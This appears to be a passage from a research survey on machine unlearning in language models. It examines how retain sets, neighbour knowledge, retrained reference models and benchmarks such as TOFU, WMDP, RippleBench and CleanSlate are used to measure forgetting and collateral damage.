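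Before using Wikitext, Li and colleagues collected retain sets of harmless text on the same subjects as the forget sets, biology and cybersecurity. But they found that their method, CUT, performed better when the retain text differed clearly in content from the forget text, because similar text led the model to relearn what it was supposed to forget.

The two-part loss may explain this. A harmless virology article and a paper on making a virus more transmissible share much of their vocabulary and background. Where the two texts overlap, the forget and retain terms pull the model's activations in opposite directions, and the retain term partly undoes the forgetting. Wikitext covers few of the same topics, so the terms conflict less and CUT can satisfy both.

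Li and colleagues chose Wikitext as the retain set because CUT couldn't make good use of the subject-specific sets, and Zephyr's virology score collapsed as a result. They published the unused sets and encouraged others to develop methods that could make better use of them. Their choice of Wikitext therefore doesn't imply that encyclopedia text represents everything worth keeping.

Maini and colleagues wrote that text close in meaning to the forget set would probably make a good retain set, because unlearning damages related knowledge most. This is plausible for their task, where one invented author's birthday reveals nothing about another's, so a method can train on the first without restoring the second. The opposite view is plausible in biology, where a fact about how viruses enter cells can help answer both harmless and dangerous questions. Close retain data is useful to the extent that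 the wanted knowledge can be separated from the unwanted.

### Three kinds of neighbour

Most work on close retain data concerns people, for whom this separation is easiest. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of neighbour. Its running example is the removal of Benedetto Varchi, an Italian humanist and historian born in Florence.

- A *direct neighbour* has a factual link to the target. Florence is one, so the model should still answer questions about the city.
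- An *indirect neighbour* resembles the target without such a link. Leonardo Bruni, another Italian historian, is an example.
- A *syntactic neighbour* is a question with similar wording, whoever it concerns. "When was Donald Trump born?" is a syntactic neighbour of "When was Benedetto Varchi born?"

A question can be more than one of these. "When was Leonardo Bruni born?" is both an indirect and a syntactic neighbour.

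Benchmarks usually cover only part of this range. TOFU's retained authors are indirect neighbours, while RWKU tests direct ones. Some datasets also miss direct neighbours because they accept one only if its Wikipedia page and the target's page link to each other. Bushipaka and colleagues point out that this rule excludes Florence as a neighbour of Varchi, because his page links to the city's page but the city's page doesn't link back.

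Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *PRMU*, choose indirect neighbours by formula. PRMU is a benchmark of 1,080 public figures for models that process both text and images. For each target, the researchers score every candidate neighbour as

$$s = N_1 + N_2 - \Delta N_3 - \Delta N_4 + N_5$$

and keep the five with the highest scores. $N_1$ is 1 if the two people share an occupation and 0 otherwise, and $N_2$ does the same for nationality. $\Delta N_3$ and $\Delta N_4$ are the differences in birth year and popularity, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $N_5$ is the similarity of their photographs on the same scale. Take a candidate with the same occupation and nationality, a birth-year difference of 0.1, a popularity difference of 0.2 and an image similarity of 0.7. The score is $1 + 1 - 0.1 - 0.2 + 0.7 = 2.4$.

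The terms have equal weight so that the researchers don't favour any type of relationship. But this means a shared occupation counts as much as the whole gap between the earliest and latest birth years, so the yes-or-no terms will often decide who is listed. The formula doesn't measure factual links or question wording.

The PRMU paper concludes that neighbours suffer clearly more than unrelated people, but some of its results don't fit this. After gradient ascent on 150 people at once, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on open text questions fell by 0.167 for neighbours and 0.163 for unrelated people. With NPO, both fell by 0.151. The targets' scores fell by only 0.184 with gradient ascent and 0.159 with NPO, so the unlearning was barely selective. When a method damages everyone about equally, testing even a well-chosen neighbour set reveals no extra damage.

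### Similar wording and collateral damage

Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, compared the three kinds of neighbour. In their main experiment, the forget set for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 150 questions and answers about ten famous people. They tested the model on 182 questions about people with mutual Wikipedia links to those ten, 150 about people in the same professions, and 212 worded similarly to the forget set questions. They kept only questions that the model could answer before unlearning.

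To measure how similar the wording of two questions was, the researchers replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder, so that "When was Nelson Mandela born?" became "When was {X} born?" They then counted the single-character edits needed to turn one masked question into the other, divided by the length of the longer one, and subtracted the result from 1. They counted questions as similar if they scored 0.75 or above. The other two groups contained only questions that scored 0.4 or below, which separates the effect of wording from that of subject.

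Chang and Lee tested gradient ascent, NPO, IDK and DPO without retain data. IDK trains the model to reply "I don't know" to forget-set questions, and DPO trains it to prefer such a reply to the original answer. They adjusted the training so that every method forgot to a similar degree. Utility was the average of four measures: word overlap, similarity of meaning, probability and factual agreement. They also ran a smaller test on TOFU, with 34 questions about other invented authors and 34 with similar wording. The table gives the percentage of utility lost, calculated from their before-and-after scores.

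| Method | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording | TOFU: other authors | TOFU: similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42 | 43 | 51 | 42 | 35 |
| NPO | 43 | 43 | 52 | 61 | 61 |
| IDK | 72 | 74 | 77 | 71 | 64 |
| DPO | 76 | 70 | 82 | 55 | 42 |

For the famous people, utility fell most on questions with similar wording under every method, and it mostly fell about equally on questions about linked people and people in the same profession. Chang and Lee conclude that wording matters more than subject. The gap is moderate, between 4 and 12 points, when every group lost at least 42% of its utility.

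In Chang and Lee's TOFU results, scores fell more on questions about other authors than on similarly worded questions under three methods, and by the same amount under NPO. This conflicts with their statement that similarly worded questions lost more there too. With only 34 questions in each group, these results don't refute the main finding, but they leave only one experiment, on one model, to support it.

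Chang and Lee also reworded the test questions, which should have removed the difference if wording alone had caused it. The similar-wording group still lost more, 56% against 49% under gradient ascent, and they infer that the effect goes beyond surface form. This group may also have lost more because it started with a higher score. After unlearning, the two groups were almost level, at 0.310 and 0.313.

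The second test kept the wording similar and changed the subject. All the forgotten facts were about people, so if subject mattered most, questions about other people should have suffered more than questions about companies. Under gradient ascent, people lost 51% and companies 84%. This is striking evidence against subject as the main driver, though the results contain apparent copying errors. (The NPO scores for companies, products, creative works and fictional characters are identical to those for gradient ascent.)

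*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the effect of wording. It compares the model's loss on template words, such as "The full name of the author is", with its loss on the keywords that state the fact. The ratio of template loss to keyword loss rose steadily during unlearning, so the method was suppressing the template more than the fact. The model would then do worse on any other question that needs the same template. When the researchers rewrote the forget questions in more varied ways, the model forgot better and kept more of its utility.

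### Training on neighbours

Chang and Lee next added a retain term and used each neighbour set in turn as the retain data. The table shows average utility across the four methods when the retain term was ordinary training on the retain set. The first two rows are for comparison.

| Retain data | Linked people | Same profession | Similar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
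| None | 0.297 | 0.310 | 0.264 |
| Linked people | 0.355 | 0.363 | 0.300 |
| Same profession | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| Similar wording | 0.330 | 0.362 | 0.410 |

Retain sets of questions about people in the same profession, the type of neighbour TOFU supplies, helped least, even on questions of that type. Questions with similar wording gave the best results on their own type and reasonable results on the other two. With a KL term instead, they gave the best results on all three types. No retain set came close to restoring the original model's performance.

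Some of the apparent benefit of retain data may come from weaker forgetting. The runs without retain data had an average forgetting score of 0.71, against 0.67 to 0.69 for the runs in the last three rows, and utility can depend strongly on how much a model forgets. When Chang and Lee trained DPO more gently, its forgetting score fell from 0.72 to 0.62 and the loss for linked people shrank from 76% to 55%. The forgetting scores for the three retain sets are closer to one another, so comparing these sets with each other is safer than comparing them with no retain data.

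Bushipaka and colleagues reached a different ranking. They removed 20 little-known people from Llama 3.1 8B, using a retain set of 293 general questions plus either 364 questions about direct neighbours or 1,144 about indirect ones. The model forgot more with direct neighbours under gradient difference and NPO, but it retained more with indirect neighbours under those two methods and DPO. Because the indirect set was about three times as large, these differences could come from the type of neighbour or the amount of data. Mixing the two types helped NPO and DPO but not gradient difference, so the paper's general advice to use diverse neighbours held for only two of the three methods.

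In the same study, MMLU did not reflect local damage. With direct neighbours and gradient difference, MMLU rose by about 1.3%, but utility on the test questions fell below 0.20 for 10 of the 20 targets, compared with an overall 0.73 before unlearning.

How a method samples the retain set also affects its results. Many studies follow TOFU in drawing one retain example for each forget example. With 400 forget questions and five passes through them, a model sees at most 2,000 of TOFU's 3,600 retain pairs. Bushipaka and colleagues found that this one-to-one sampling preserved utility but produced little forgetting in the same number of passes. They got better results by repeating the forget questions until the model had seen the whole retain set, and often better still by pairing each target with its own neighbours.

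*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares neighbours with general text more cleanly. Its system, MAGE, takes only a target's name as input. It prompts the model about the person ten times, keeps the people and works that appear in at least a fifth of the answers, and repeats the process with those. It then generates questions whose answers are neighbours rather than the target. For example, when the target is Taylor Swift, the answer to one question is Ed Sheeran.

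One study used MAGE to remove famous people from Llama-2-7B, with either neighbour questions or general wiki text as the retain data. The original model scored 0.690 on RWKU's neighbour test. With ordinary training as the retain term, the unlearned model scored 0.584 with neighbour data and 0.564 with wiki text. With a KL term, the scores were 0.616 and 0.603. Neighbour data therefore prevented about 15% of the loss in both cases, but made forgetting very slightly weaker. The gain is small and averaged over eight targets, but the test questions came from a separate benchmark, so it wasn't simply the result of training on them.

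### When the test resembles the training data

Many retention scores lack that separation. MUSE measures utility with questions about the same texts used in the retain term. The overlap is even closer in TOFU, where gradient difference trains on questions and answers about the retained authors, and the benchmark then tests the model on questions from that same collection.

Testing this way gives circular evidence of general retention, because it covers the same kind of data the method was trained to preserve. Chang and Lee's results suggest how much this can inflate a method's score. Compared with using no retain data, training on questions with similar wording raised utility by 0.15 on that type of question, but by only 0.03 on questions about linked people and 0.05 on questions about people in the same profession. Someone who tested only on similar wording would therefore have overestimated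 the benefit elsewhere. The other two retain sets showed little or no extra benefit on their own type of question, so the size of the bias is hard to predict.

A good reply to this objection is that preserving performance on the retain distribution is sometimes the whole task. Suppose a company has trained a model on its customers' records and one customer asks for deletion. The company wants the model to handle the remaining records as before. It still has those records, so it can legitimately train on them, and testing on them measures what it cares about. The formal definition of unlearning supports this view, because the retrained reference model also learns from the retain set. TOFU and MUSE imitate this situation.

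A retain set tests whether a model still knows the remaining records, but not what it knew before it saw any of them. A company that deletes records from its model presumably also wants the model to keep its arithmetic and its grasp of ordinary language, and the retain score doesn't test those. TOFU partly deals with this by including questions about real authors and world facts. Its utility score is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three for each of these two sets and three for the retained authors. A model that scored 1.0 on all three measures for retained authors but 0.5 on the other six would have a utility of 0.60.

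Researchers can also reduce the circularity while keeping the retain distribution if they set aside some retain items for testing only. Bushipaka and colleagues set aside 738 questions that played no part in the unlearning. Maini and colleagues suggest a harder option for a future version of TOFU, which is to forbid methods from training on the original retain set at all.

That reply hardly applies to hazardous knowledge. Removing bioweapons knowledge from a model is meant to leave everything else it knows intact, and Wikitext only stands in for that. Retained ability therefore has to be tested on other data, as it was with MMLU in the original WMDP experiments. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) both describe MMLU as WMDP's retain set, although Li and colleagues used it only for testing. If a method did train on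 MMLU questions, a stable MMLU score would be weak evidence that the model had kept its other knowledge.

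## Which losses count as damage

Every retention score depends on a decision about what the model should keep. That decision is easy for an invented author in TOFU but often difficult for a real subject. For example, CUT reduced Zephyr's virology score to the level of guessing. Whether that was collateral damage depends on how much virology the model was supposed to lose.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives other examples of requests that leave the target unclear. If a model must forget how to help build a bomb, someone has to decide whether to remove only step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too. A request to forget Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussion of their adaptations. Whatever researchers put in the retain set is no longer part of the target, so the retain set defines the effective forget set, as *Forget Narrowly, Retain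 Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts it. The paper adds that current datasets don't mark this boundary in any detail.

Damage can be defined in two main ways. On the retrained-reference view, it is anything the unlearned model has lost that a model trained without the forget set would still have. On the purpose-based view, it is any loss that wasn't necessary for the purpose of the removal.

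### The retrained reference as a standard

Training involves random choices, so the formal definition of unlearning compares the range of models that unlearning could produce with the range that retraining could produce. A common version requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in S] + \delta$$

and the same with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two ranges are identical. Checking this directly would mean training the model many times. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition for image classifiers called for more than 500 copies, which Maini and colleagues consider infeasible for language models. Researchers therefore compare test scores. If $s(q)$ is the score on test $q$, then

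$$\text{damage}(q) = s_{\text{retrained}}(q) - s_{\text{unlearned}}(q)$$

Suppose the original model scores 80, the reference 70 and the unlearned model 65. The score has fallen by 15 points, but 10 of those come from deleting the data and only 5 are damage. If the unlearned model had stayed at 80, the 10 points above the reference would suggest that the forget set still influenced it.

TOFU and MUSE can use this standard because the researchers add the target material themselves. TOFU trains an existing model on the invented authors for five epochs, so training a reference model without the forgotten ones takes at most another five epochs. MUSE does the same with news articles published after its base model's release. For the books task, it uses a base model whose original training data didn't include the Harry Potter books.

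The comparison in TOFU is very sensitive. Maini and colleagues trained one Llama-2-7B on all the authors in the dataset and another on all but 20 of them. Their statistical test, run on questions about those 20, easily distinguished the two models ($p \approx 2 \times 10^{-19}$).

Comparing a model with the reference can also reveal damage that a combined score hides. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no retain set. It suppresses only the least predictable tokens in the forget text, such as names and dates, and holds the model's predictions steady on the rest. On TOFU, the SHRED model had an overall utility of 0.66, better than the reference's 0.61. But its average probability for correct answers about retained authors was 0.74, against 0.99 for the reference, which is clear damage by the reference standard. Its overall score was still higher because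 it gave better answers about real authors and world facts, which the initial training on invented authors had suppressed.

### Why hazardous knowledge has no agreed reference

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts TOFU, where the target is isolated from the model's other abilities, with dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge can be used for both harmless and harmful purposes. In a dual-use subject, it is unclear what the reference should be, even if the compute needed for retraining were not a problem.

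Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two goals in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. *Untraining* removes the influence of the specific examples in the forget set, so the result is compared with a model trained without them. They use *unlearning* to mean removing a whole concept or behaviour, of which the forget set is only a sample. The comparison is then with a model trained without any example of the concept. They acknowledge that in practice nobody may be able to list all those examples. With a public model, the forget texts may not have been in the training data.

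The two references lead to very different conclusions about WMDP. A Zephyr trained without the sampled biology papers would probably know almost as much virology as before, since textbooks, encyclopedias and other papers cover the same ground. Compared with that model, most of CUT's drop on WMDP would count as damage. A Zephyr trained without any text on the subject would do badly on WMDP, as intended, but also in a virology course. To build it, someone would have to decide whether an introductory textbook belongs to the concept, which is the original dispute. *ConceptGuard* (2026) points out that filtering a dual-use concept out of the training data would also remove its benign uses. Compared with a model trained that way, losing those uses would not count as damage, even though that is the loss people worry about.

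Yoon and colleagues conclude that WMDP measures capability suppression, and that "machine unlearning" should mean matching a model retrained on all the data except a precisely specified forget set. Where full retraining is impossible, they suggest stating a substitute, such as a smaller retraining study or a saved copy of the model from before it saw the forget set. They accept that removing hazardous knowledge is worthwhile, but want researchers to judge it by standards specific to that goal.

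### How well WMDP matches its forget texts

Hu, Rostami and colleagues checked how many WMDP questions a model could have learned to answer from the supplied forget texts. For each question, they searched the texts for words of seven or more characters from the correct answer, excluding very common ones. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the 1,273 biology questions, but only 46.1% of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

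Hu, Rostami and colleagues then read the first five cybersecurity matches and found that four were coincidences. In one, the answer was about special characters in Windows passwords, but the matching text only contained the word "specially" in a passage about phone memory. The other match contained information useful for its question, a command pattern in a hacking tool. They estimate that the forget texts contain information useful for answering 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

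This estimate of about 9% (one fifth of 46.1%) is very rough, because with only five cases the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to a third. A keyword search also misses texts that teach the same thing in different words. Still, a weaker match in cybersecurity makes sense, because Li and colleagues took the biology texts from papers used to write the questions but collected the cybersecurity texts by searching GitHub for related topics.

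SHRED lowered the cybersecurity score by only 3 to 5 points before MMLU began to collapse. Hu, Rostami and colleagues argue that RMU achieves larger drops by disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole field, including questions that the forget texts never covered. If they are right, a model trained without those texts would still answer most of these questions, and RMU's extra forgetting would be damage. On the purpose-based view it is a success, because Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalise from limited samples to a whole area of hazardous knowledge. (The SHRED paper presents WMDP as assuming that models learned the hazardous knowledge from these particular texts, but Li and colleagues' approach doesn't need that assumption.)

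### A virology exam question

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. They want to keep general biology and eliminate the ability to make a weapon such as smallpox. To do this, they remove the level in between, which includes expert virology and methods for reconstructing viruses. They therefore remove some legitimate knowledge intentionally. For example, the material they target includes questions on engineered viral vectors, which they acknowledge have major benefits for gene therapy. They think wide public access to this knowledge would add little value and could do harm, though a student of gene therapy might reasonably disagree.

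By their standard, CUT's loss of introductory virology was damage. It also counts as damage if the unlearned model is compared with a model trained without the sampled papers, but not if it is compared with one trained without any virology.

Li and colleagues also suggest offering the original model to approved users, such as virology researchers. This would reduce the practical harm of removing too much knowledge, but mainly for people who can get approval.

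### A fact that follows from kept facts

Suppose a man asks a developer to remove his father's name from a model that also knows his mother's name and whom she was married to when he was born. If a model retrained without the father's name could work it out from those two facts, the unlearned model should be able to as well, and blocking the inference would count as damage. But the removal fails to protect the man's privacy if anyone can get the name by asking two questions. To protect it, the developer would have to remove one of the two facts or stop the model from combining them, and that loss would be a necessary part of the removal. Yoon and colleagues note that even formal rules for handling implied facts require choices about scope that the training data doesn't determine.

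A statistical version of this problem affects TOFU. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy rose on held-out questions too, although facts about one invented person shouldn't help with another. Some of the gain may come from learning the question format, but the researchers attribute it to spurious correlations in the data. A retrained reference model accounts for this because it has learned from the same retained authors. A rule that counts any correct answer about a forgotten author as a failure would penalise the model for what it legitimately learned elsewhere.

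### Two facts in one passage

A biography may give someone's birth date and career in the same paragraph, and the person may want only the date removed. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, tested how the layout of the training text affects this kind of selective removal. They trained models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, then tried to remove 100 randomly chosen facts with gradient ascent and task vectors. One version of the training data stated each fact in a separate text, while another combined the same facts into paragraphs, each about one person.

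They ran each method at increasing strength and plotted the knowledge retained against the knowledge forgotten, both as shares of their starting values. They then measured the area under the curve. An area of 1 would mean that the model forgot everything it should before losing anything else, and 0.5 means that it lost both kinds of fact at the same rate. The ranges below cover both methods, each run with either one or three wordings of every fact to be forgotten.

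| Training text and target | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| One fact per text | 0.62–0.72 | 0.63–0.67 |
| Facts mixed together in a paragraph | 0.49–0.56 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Paragraph with a separate sentence for each fact | 0.60–0.69 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Mixed paragraphs, removing everything about 10 people | 0.55–0.59 | 0.55–0.56 |

With mixed paragraphs, unlearning was barely selective, and in some Gemma runs the model lost the retained facts faster than the targets. Giving each fact its own sentence restored most of the selectivity. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model learns facts together when their wording is intertwined, perhaps by attaching them all to its representation of the person's name. Gradient ascent was an exception in a version based on TOFU, where it still scored 0.58 on mixed paragraphs. The experiments cover only facts that the models learned in fine-tuning, so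 they are indirect evidence about facts learned in pretraining.

On the retrained-reference view, whether losing the career counts as damage depends on what the developer would delete before retraining. If the developer deleted the whole paragraph and no other text described the career, the reference model wouldn't learn about it either, so the loss wouldn't be damage. If the developer deleted only the birth date, it would. On the purpose-based view, the loss is damage either way, because the person asked the model to forget only the date. Developers can't easily prepare for such requests, however. Wu and colleagues point out that some celebrities may want models to forget the family details on their Wikipedia pages, while others may prefer to keep them.

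### A refusal that hides surviving knowledge

One TOFU question asks for the birth date of an invented author, which is 9 June 1951. In an example from the SHRED paper, the retrained reference makes up a date in 1971, while a model trained with DPO says it can't provide the information. By the reference standard the refusal is wrong, because a model that had never seen the author's details would have guessed. (SHRED's own model answers 25 March 1951, which the researchers count as invented, though the year is correct.)

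Many users would prefer a refusal to a false date. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding an answer is often enough when the goal is only to control what the model outputs. It isn't enough for Li and colleagues, who want to protect against users who get around refusals.

Hu, Rostami and colleagues tested for surviving knowledge by briefly retraining unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU questions. The average probability of the correct forget-set answers rose by 0.67 after RMU, 0.47 after NPO and 0.15 after SHRED. The retrained reference model had nothing to recover, and its average rose by only 0.05 from learning the 40 examples. Most of the larger increases therefore probably came from knowledge that unlearning had hidden.

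Both views count a model's refusal to answer a harmless question as damage if the reference model would have answered it. The user gets no answer whether the model has lost the knowledge or still has it and refuses, but the answer should be easier to restore if the knowledge survives.

### When an unchanged MMLU score is a warning

If MMLU tests some of the knowledge that a model should lose, complete forgetting must lower the score. When Li and colleagues removed knowledge of law from Zephyr, for instance, the intended loss alone accounted for about 4 points of MMLU, so an unchanged score would have meant that the method had failed. Researchers still usually treat an unchanged score as the ideal result.

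Yoon and colleagues make the same argument about skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's solutions to math problems without permission and must then remove the solutions' influence. If the model learned its math skills from those solutions, a high score on new problems is evidence that the removal failed, even though it would look like excellent retention.

When the target is hazardous knowledge, the expected drop in MMLU depends on how much of the knowledge it tests counts as hazardous. If the target included everything in MMLU's virology and computer security questions, reducing both subjects to guessing would lower Zephyr's overall score from 58.5% to 57.9%. If the target included none of it, the score should stay at 58.5%. Zephyr scores 57.0% after unlearning with CUT, which is below both figures, so some of the loss looks like damage in either case. But a method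 that left MMLU at exactly 58.5% could have kept introductory virology as intended, or could have failed to remove expert virology. Subject scores would help more if researchers stated beforehand which subjects should fall, and by how much.

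## How damage spreads from the forgotten material

Unlearning usually does the most damage to knowledge that resembles the forget set, so a broad test such as MMLU can miss most of the damage. Researchers have measured how quickly the damage fades as knowledge becomes less similar to the forget set, and have proposed two related explanations, overlapping gradients and shared representations.

### Same topic and other topics

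In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the spread with 100 forget sets. They converted Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103 to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meaning, and grouped these into ten topics. Each topic supplied ten forget sets of 50 passages. They unlearned each set separately from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using each of three methods: gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL lowers the score that a frozen copy of the model gives to each correct next token, then trains the model to imitate the result.

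The measure was the model's perplexity after each run divided by its perplexity before unlearning, calculated separately for the forget set, other passages on the same topic, and passages on the other nine topics. With gradient ascent on Llama, this ratio was 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on the same topic and 2.42 on other topics. The average ratios followed the same order for every combination of model and method, but their size varied widely. On the forget set, gradient ascent gave a ratio of 12.85 for Qwen, while NPO and UNDIAL gave ratios of only 1.05 to 1.65 for either model.

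A rise in perplexity doesn't prove that the model has lost facts, so Su and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages. They tried these only on Llama with gradient ascent.

| Source of questions | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
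| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell more where perplexity rose more, but the drop was only 0.7 points larger for the same topic than for other topics, which is weak evidence that being on the same topic made the model lose more answers. On other topics, perplexity more than doubled while accuracy fell by 2.9 points, so much of the rise in perplexity probably reflects poorer prediction of text in general. It could also reflect facts that the model now recalls less reliably but can still pick out of a list.

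### The leakage ratio

Methods that forget more also tend to damage more, so Su and colleagues divide the damage on an evaluation set $e$ by the damage on the forget set $f$. They call the result the collateral damage ratio, and *leakage ratio* is a shorter name for it:

$$\rho = \frac{\log\left(\text{PPL}_e^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\text{PPL}_f^{\text{after}} / \text{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

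Each logarithm is the rise in average loss per token. A ratio of 0 means the loss on the evaluation text did not rise, 1 means it rose as much as the loss on the forget set, and above 1 means it rose more.

For Llama with gradient ascent, the average figures give $\ln 3.80 / \ln 5.20 = 1.335 / 1.649 \approx 0.81$ for the same topic and $\ln 2.42 / \ln 5.20 \approx 0.54$ for other topics. By this measure the unlearning was barely selective, since passages on unrelated topics were damaged over half as much as the target. The unlearning looks more selective in the multiple-choice results, where the drop on same-topic questions was 39% of the drop on forget-set questions and the drop on other topics was 31%. The perplexity figures from the same check give leakage ratios of 0.78 for the same topic and 0.52 for other topics.

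The leakage ratio does not measure how large the damage is. A method that raised perplexity by 5% on the forget set and 4% on other text on the same topic would have a ratio of 0.80, almost the same as gradient ascent's, even though it would hardly have changed the model.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

Su and colleagues then tried to predict the leakage ratio from the texts alone. For each pair of a forget set and an evaluation set, they computed 80 features, such as passage length, variety of vocabulary and the distance between the two sets' average embeddings. They trained three standard statistical predictors on these features. In the first test, the predictors learned from eight topics and predicted leakage for forget sets from a ninth. The best predictor for each method explained 82% to 85% of the variation in leakage for Llama, and 53% to 87% for Qwen. On a tenth topic, which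 they had kept out of the first test, the best predictors explained 58% to 87% for Llama and 69% to 89% for Qwen.

These ranges somewhat overstate how well the predictors work, because the best predictor differs from case to case and nobody would know in advance which one to trust. For Qwen with gradient ascent, one predictor explained 87% of the variation in the first test but only 26% on the tenth topic.

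The paper also gives conflicting figures for how well the predictors rank pairs from most to least damaged, which is their recommended use. In one place the rank correlation (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a useless one) reaches 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. A later experiment on Llama, apparently with the same test, gives 0.54 and 0.59. If the lower figures are right, a developer could use the predictions to flag forget sets for closer inspection, but not to choose reliably between two similar sets.

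The most informative feature was the distance between the average embeddings of the forget set and the evaluation set. Damage spread more when the two were closer. It was also greater when the forget passages were long and resembled one another. Other features also mattered for some methods. Limiting the features to those that compare the average embeddings lowered the rank correlation on Llama from 0.54 to 0.43 for gradient ascent and from 0.56 to 0.35 for NPO, but left it at about 0.6 for UNDIAL.

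The largest damage figures come from gradient ascent without a retain term, so they overstate the damage that a method with a retain term would cause. Su and colleagues also kept the training settings fixed, whereas a developer would probably tune them for each request.

### Distance curves for methods with a retain term

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested methods that people are more likely to use. They started from 584 topics in WMDP's biology questions and retrieved the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each topic. A language model then wrote five multiple-choice questions per article, and filtering left 352,961 distinct questions. With these, the researchers could plot accuracy against distance from the hazardous material. For the topic of anthrax attacks, nearby articles cover the anthrax bacterium and more distant ones cover other terrorist plots.

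Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including models trained with RMU and gradient difference, which both have retain terms. Every version lost the most accuracy on topics close to the forgotten material, and most recovered on more distant topics. With gradient difference and TAR, a method designed to resist later retraining, accuracy stayed well below the original model's at all distances. A retain term therefore doesn't guarantee that damage stays local. Rinberg and colleagues note that an earlier study scored the same methods on MMLU and reported only minimal losses.

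The shape of the curve seems to depend more on the method than on the model. The curve for ELM, another method for erasing a subject, was nearly the same on four models, and RMU's curve barely differed between the two models where the researchers tried it.

Accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact. But WMDP asks for specialist knowledge, and many facts in a Wikipedia article on a dangerous pathogen are harmless, so part of this difference is what the methods should achieve. RMU's usual retain set is also Wikipedia text, which could protect accuracy on questions from Wikipedia more than on other questions equally far from the forgotten material.

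### Turning a request into a forget set

The experiments so far start with a given forget set. But a songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song doesn't supply a forget set, so the developer has to decide which text to train on. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies this step with CleanSlate, a benchmark of 4,616 songs from the US charts and 50 books.

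The test checks for word-for-word copying. It divides each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters and gives the model the first 100 characters of each window. A window counts as extractable if the model assigns a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact 100 characters that follow. An unlearning request normally names 50 works. Ideally, no window from those works would be extractable afterward, and the model could still reproduce other works, answer factual questions about all the works, and do well on general tests.

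Finding the right text is difficult because popular works spread widely. In one training corpus, pieces of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents. Its lyrics turn up online in places such as a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A corpus can also overlap with a work released after it was compiled. About 20% of a song by The Weeknd matched an earlier corpus because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

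Jha and colleagues first built forget sets by simple text matching. One search tool found passages that shared many words with the requested work, and another found exact matching strings. They also tried an "evaluation-aware" approach that used every window of the requested work, including those in the test. They meant this as a check on the benchmark, since a real developer wouldn't know the test windows.

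With SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO, text matching did poorly. Averaged over six models, it removed about 21% of the extractable windows in the requested works and 23% to 26% of those in works that nobody had asked to suppress. The evaluation-aware sets removed 99% and 86%. The researchers then reused the same forget sets with other unlearning methods on three of the models, with these average results:

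| Forget set | Method | Requested windows removed | Other works' windows removed | Change on general tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Shared words | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Shared words | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Exact strings | SimNPO | 7.9% | 20.6% | −0.4 |
| Exact strings | UNDIAL | 84.5% | 79.0% | −2.0 |
| Exact strings | RMU | 34.8% | 44.3% | −17.6 |
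| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

Jha and colleagues argue that shared text is an imperfect guide to what lets a model continue a work. That is plausible, but UNDIAL's 98% shows that the matched text was enough for strong suppression. SimNPO's weak results may come largely from weak training. It made one pass through the forget set with the forget term at an eighth of the retain term's weight, while UNDIAL made two passes with equal weights. The matched sets were also smaller, so the model received fewer updates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the shared-words set in the table had 2,901 windows, compared with 8,513 in the evaluation-aware set.

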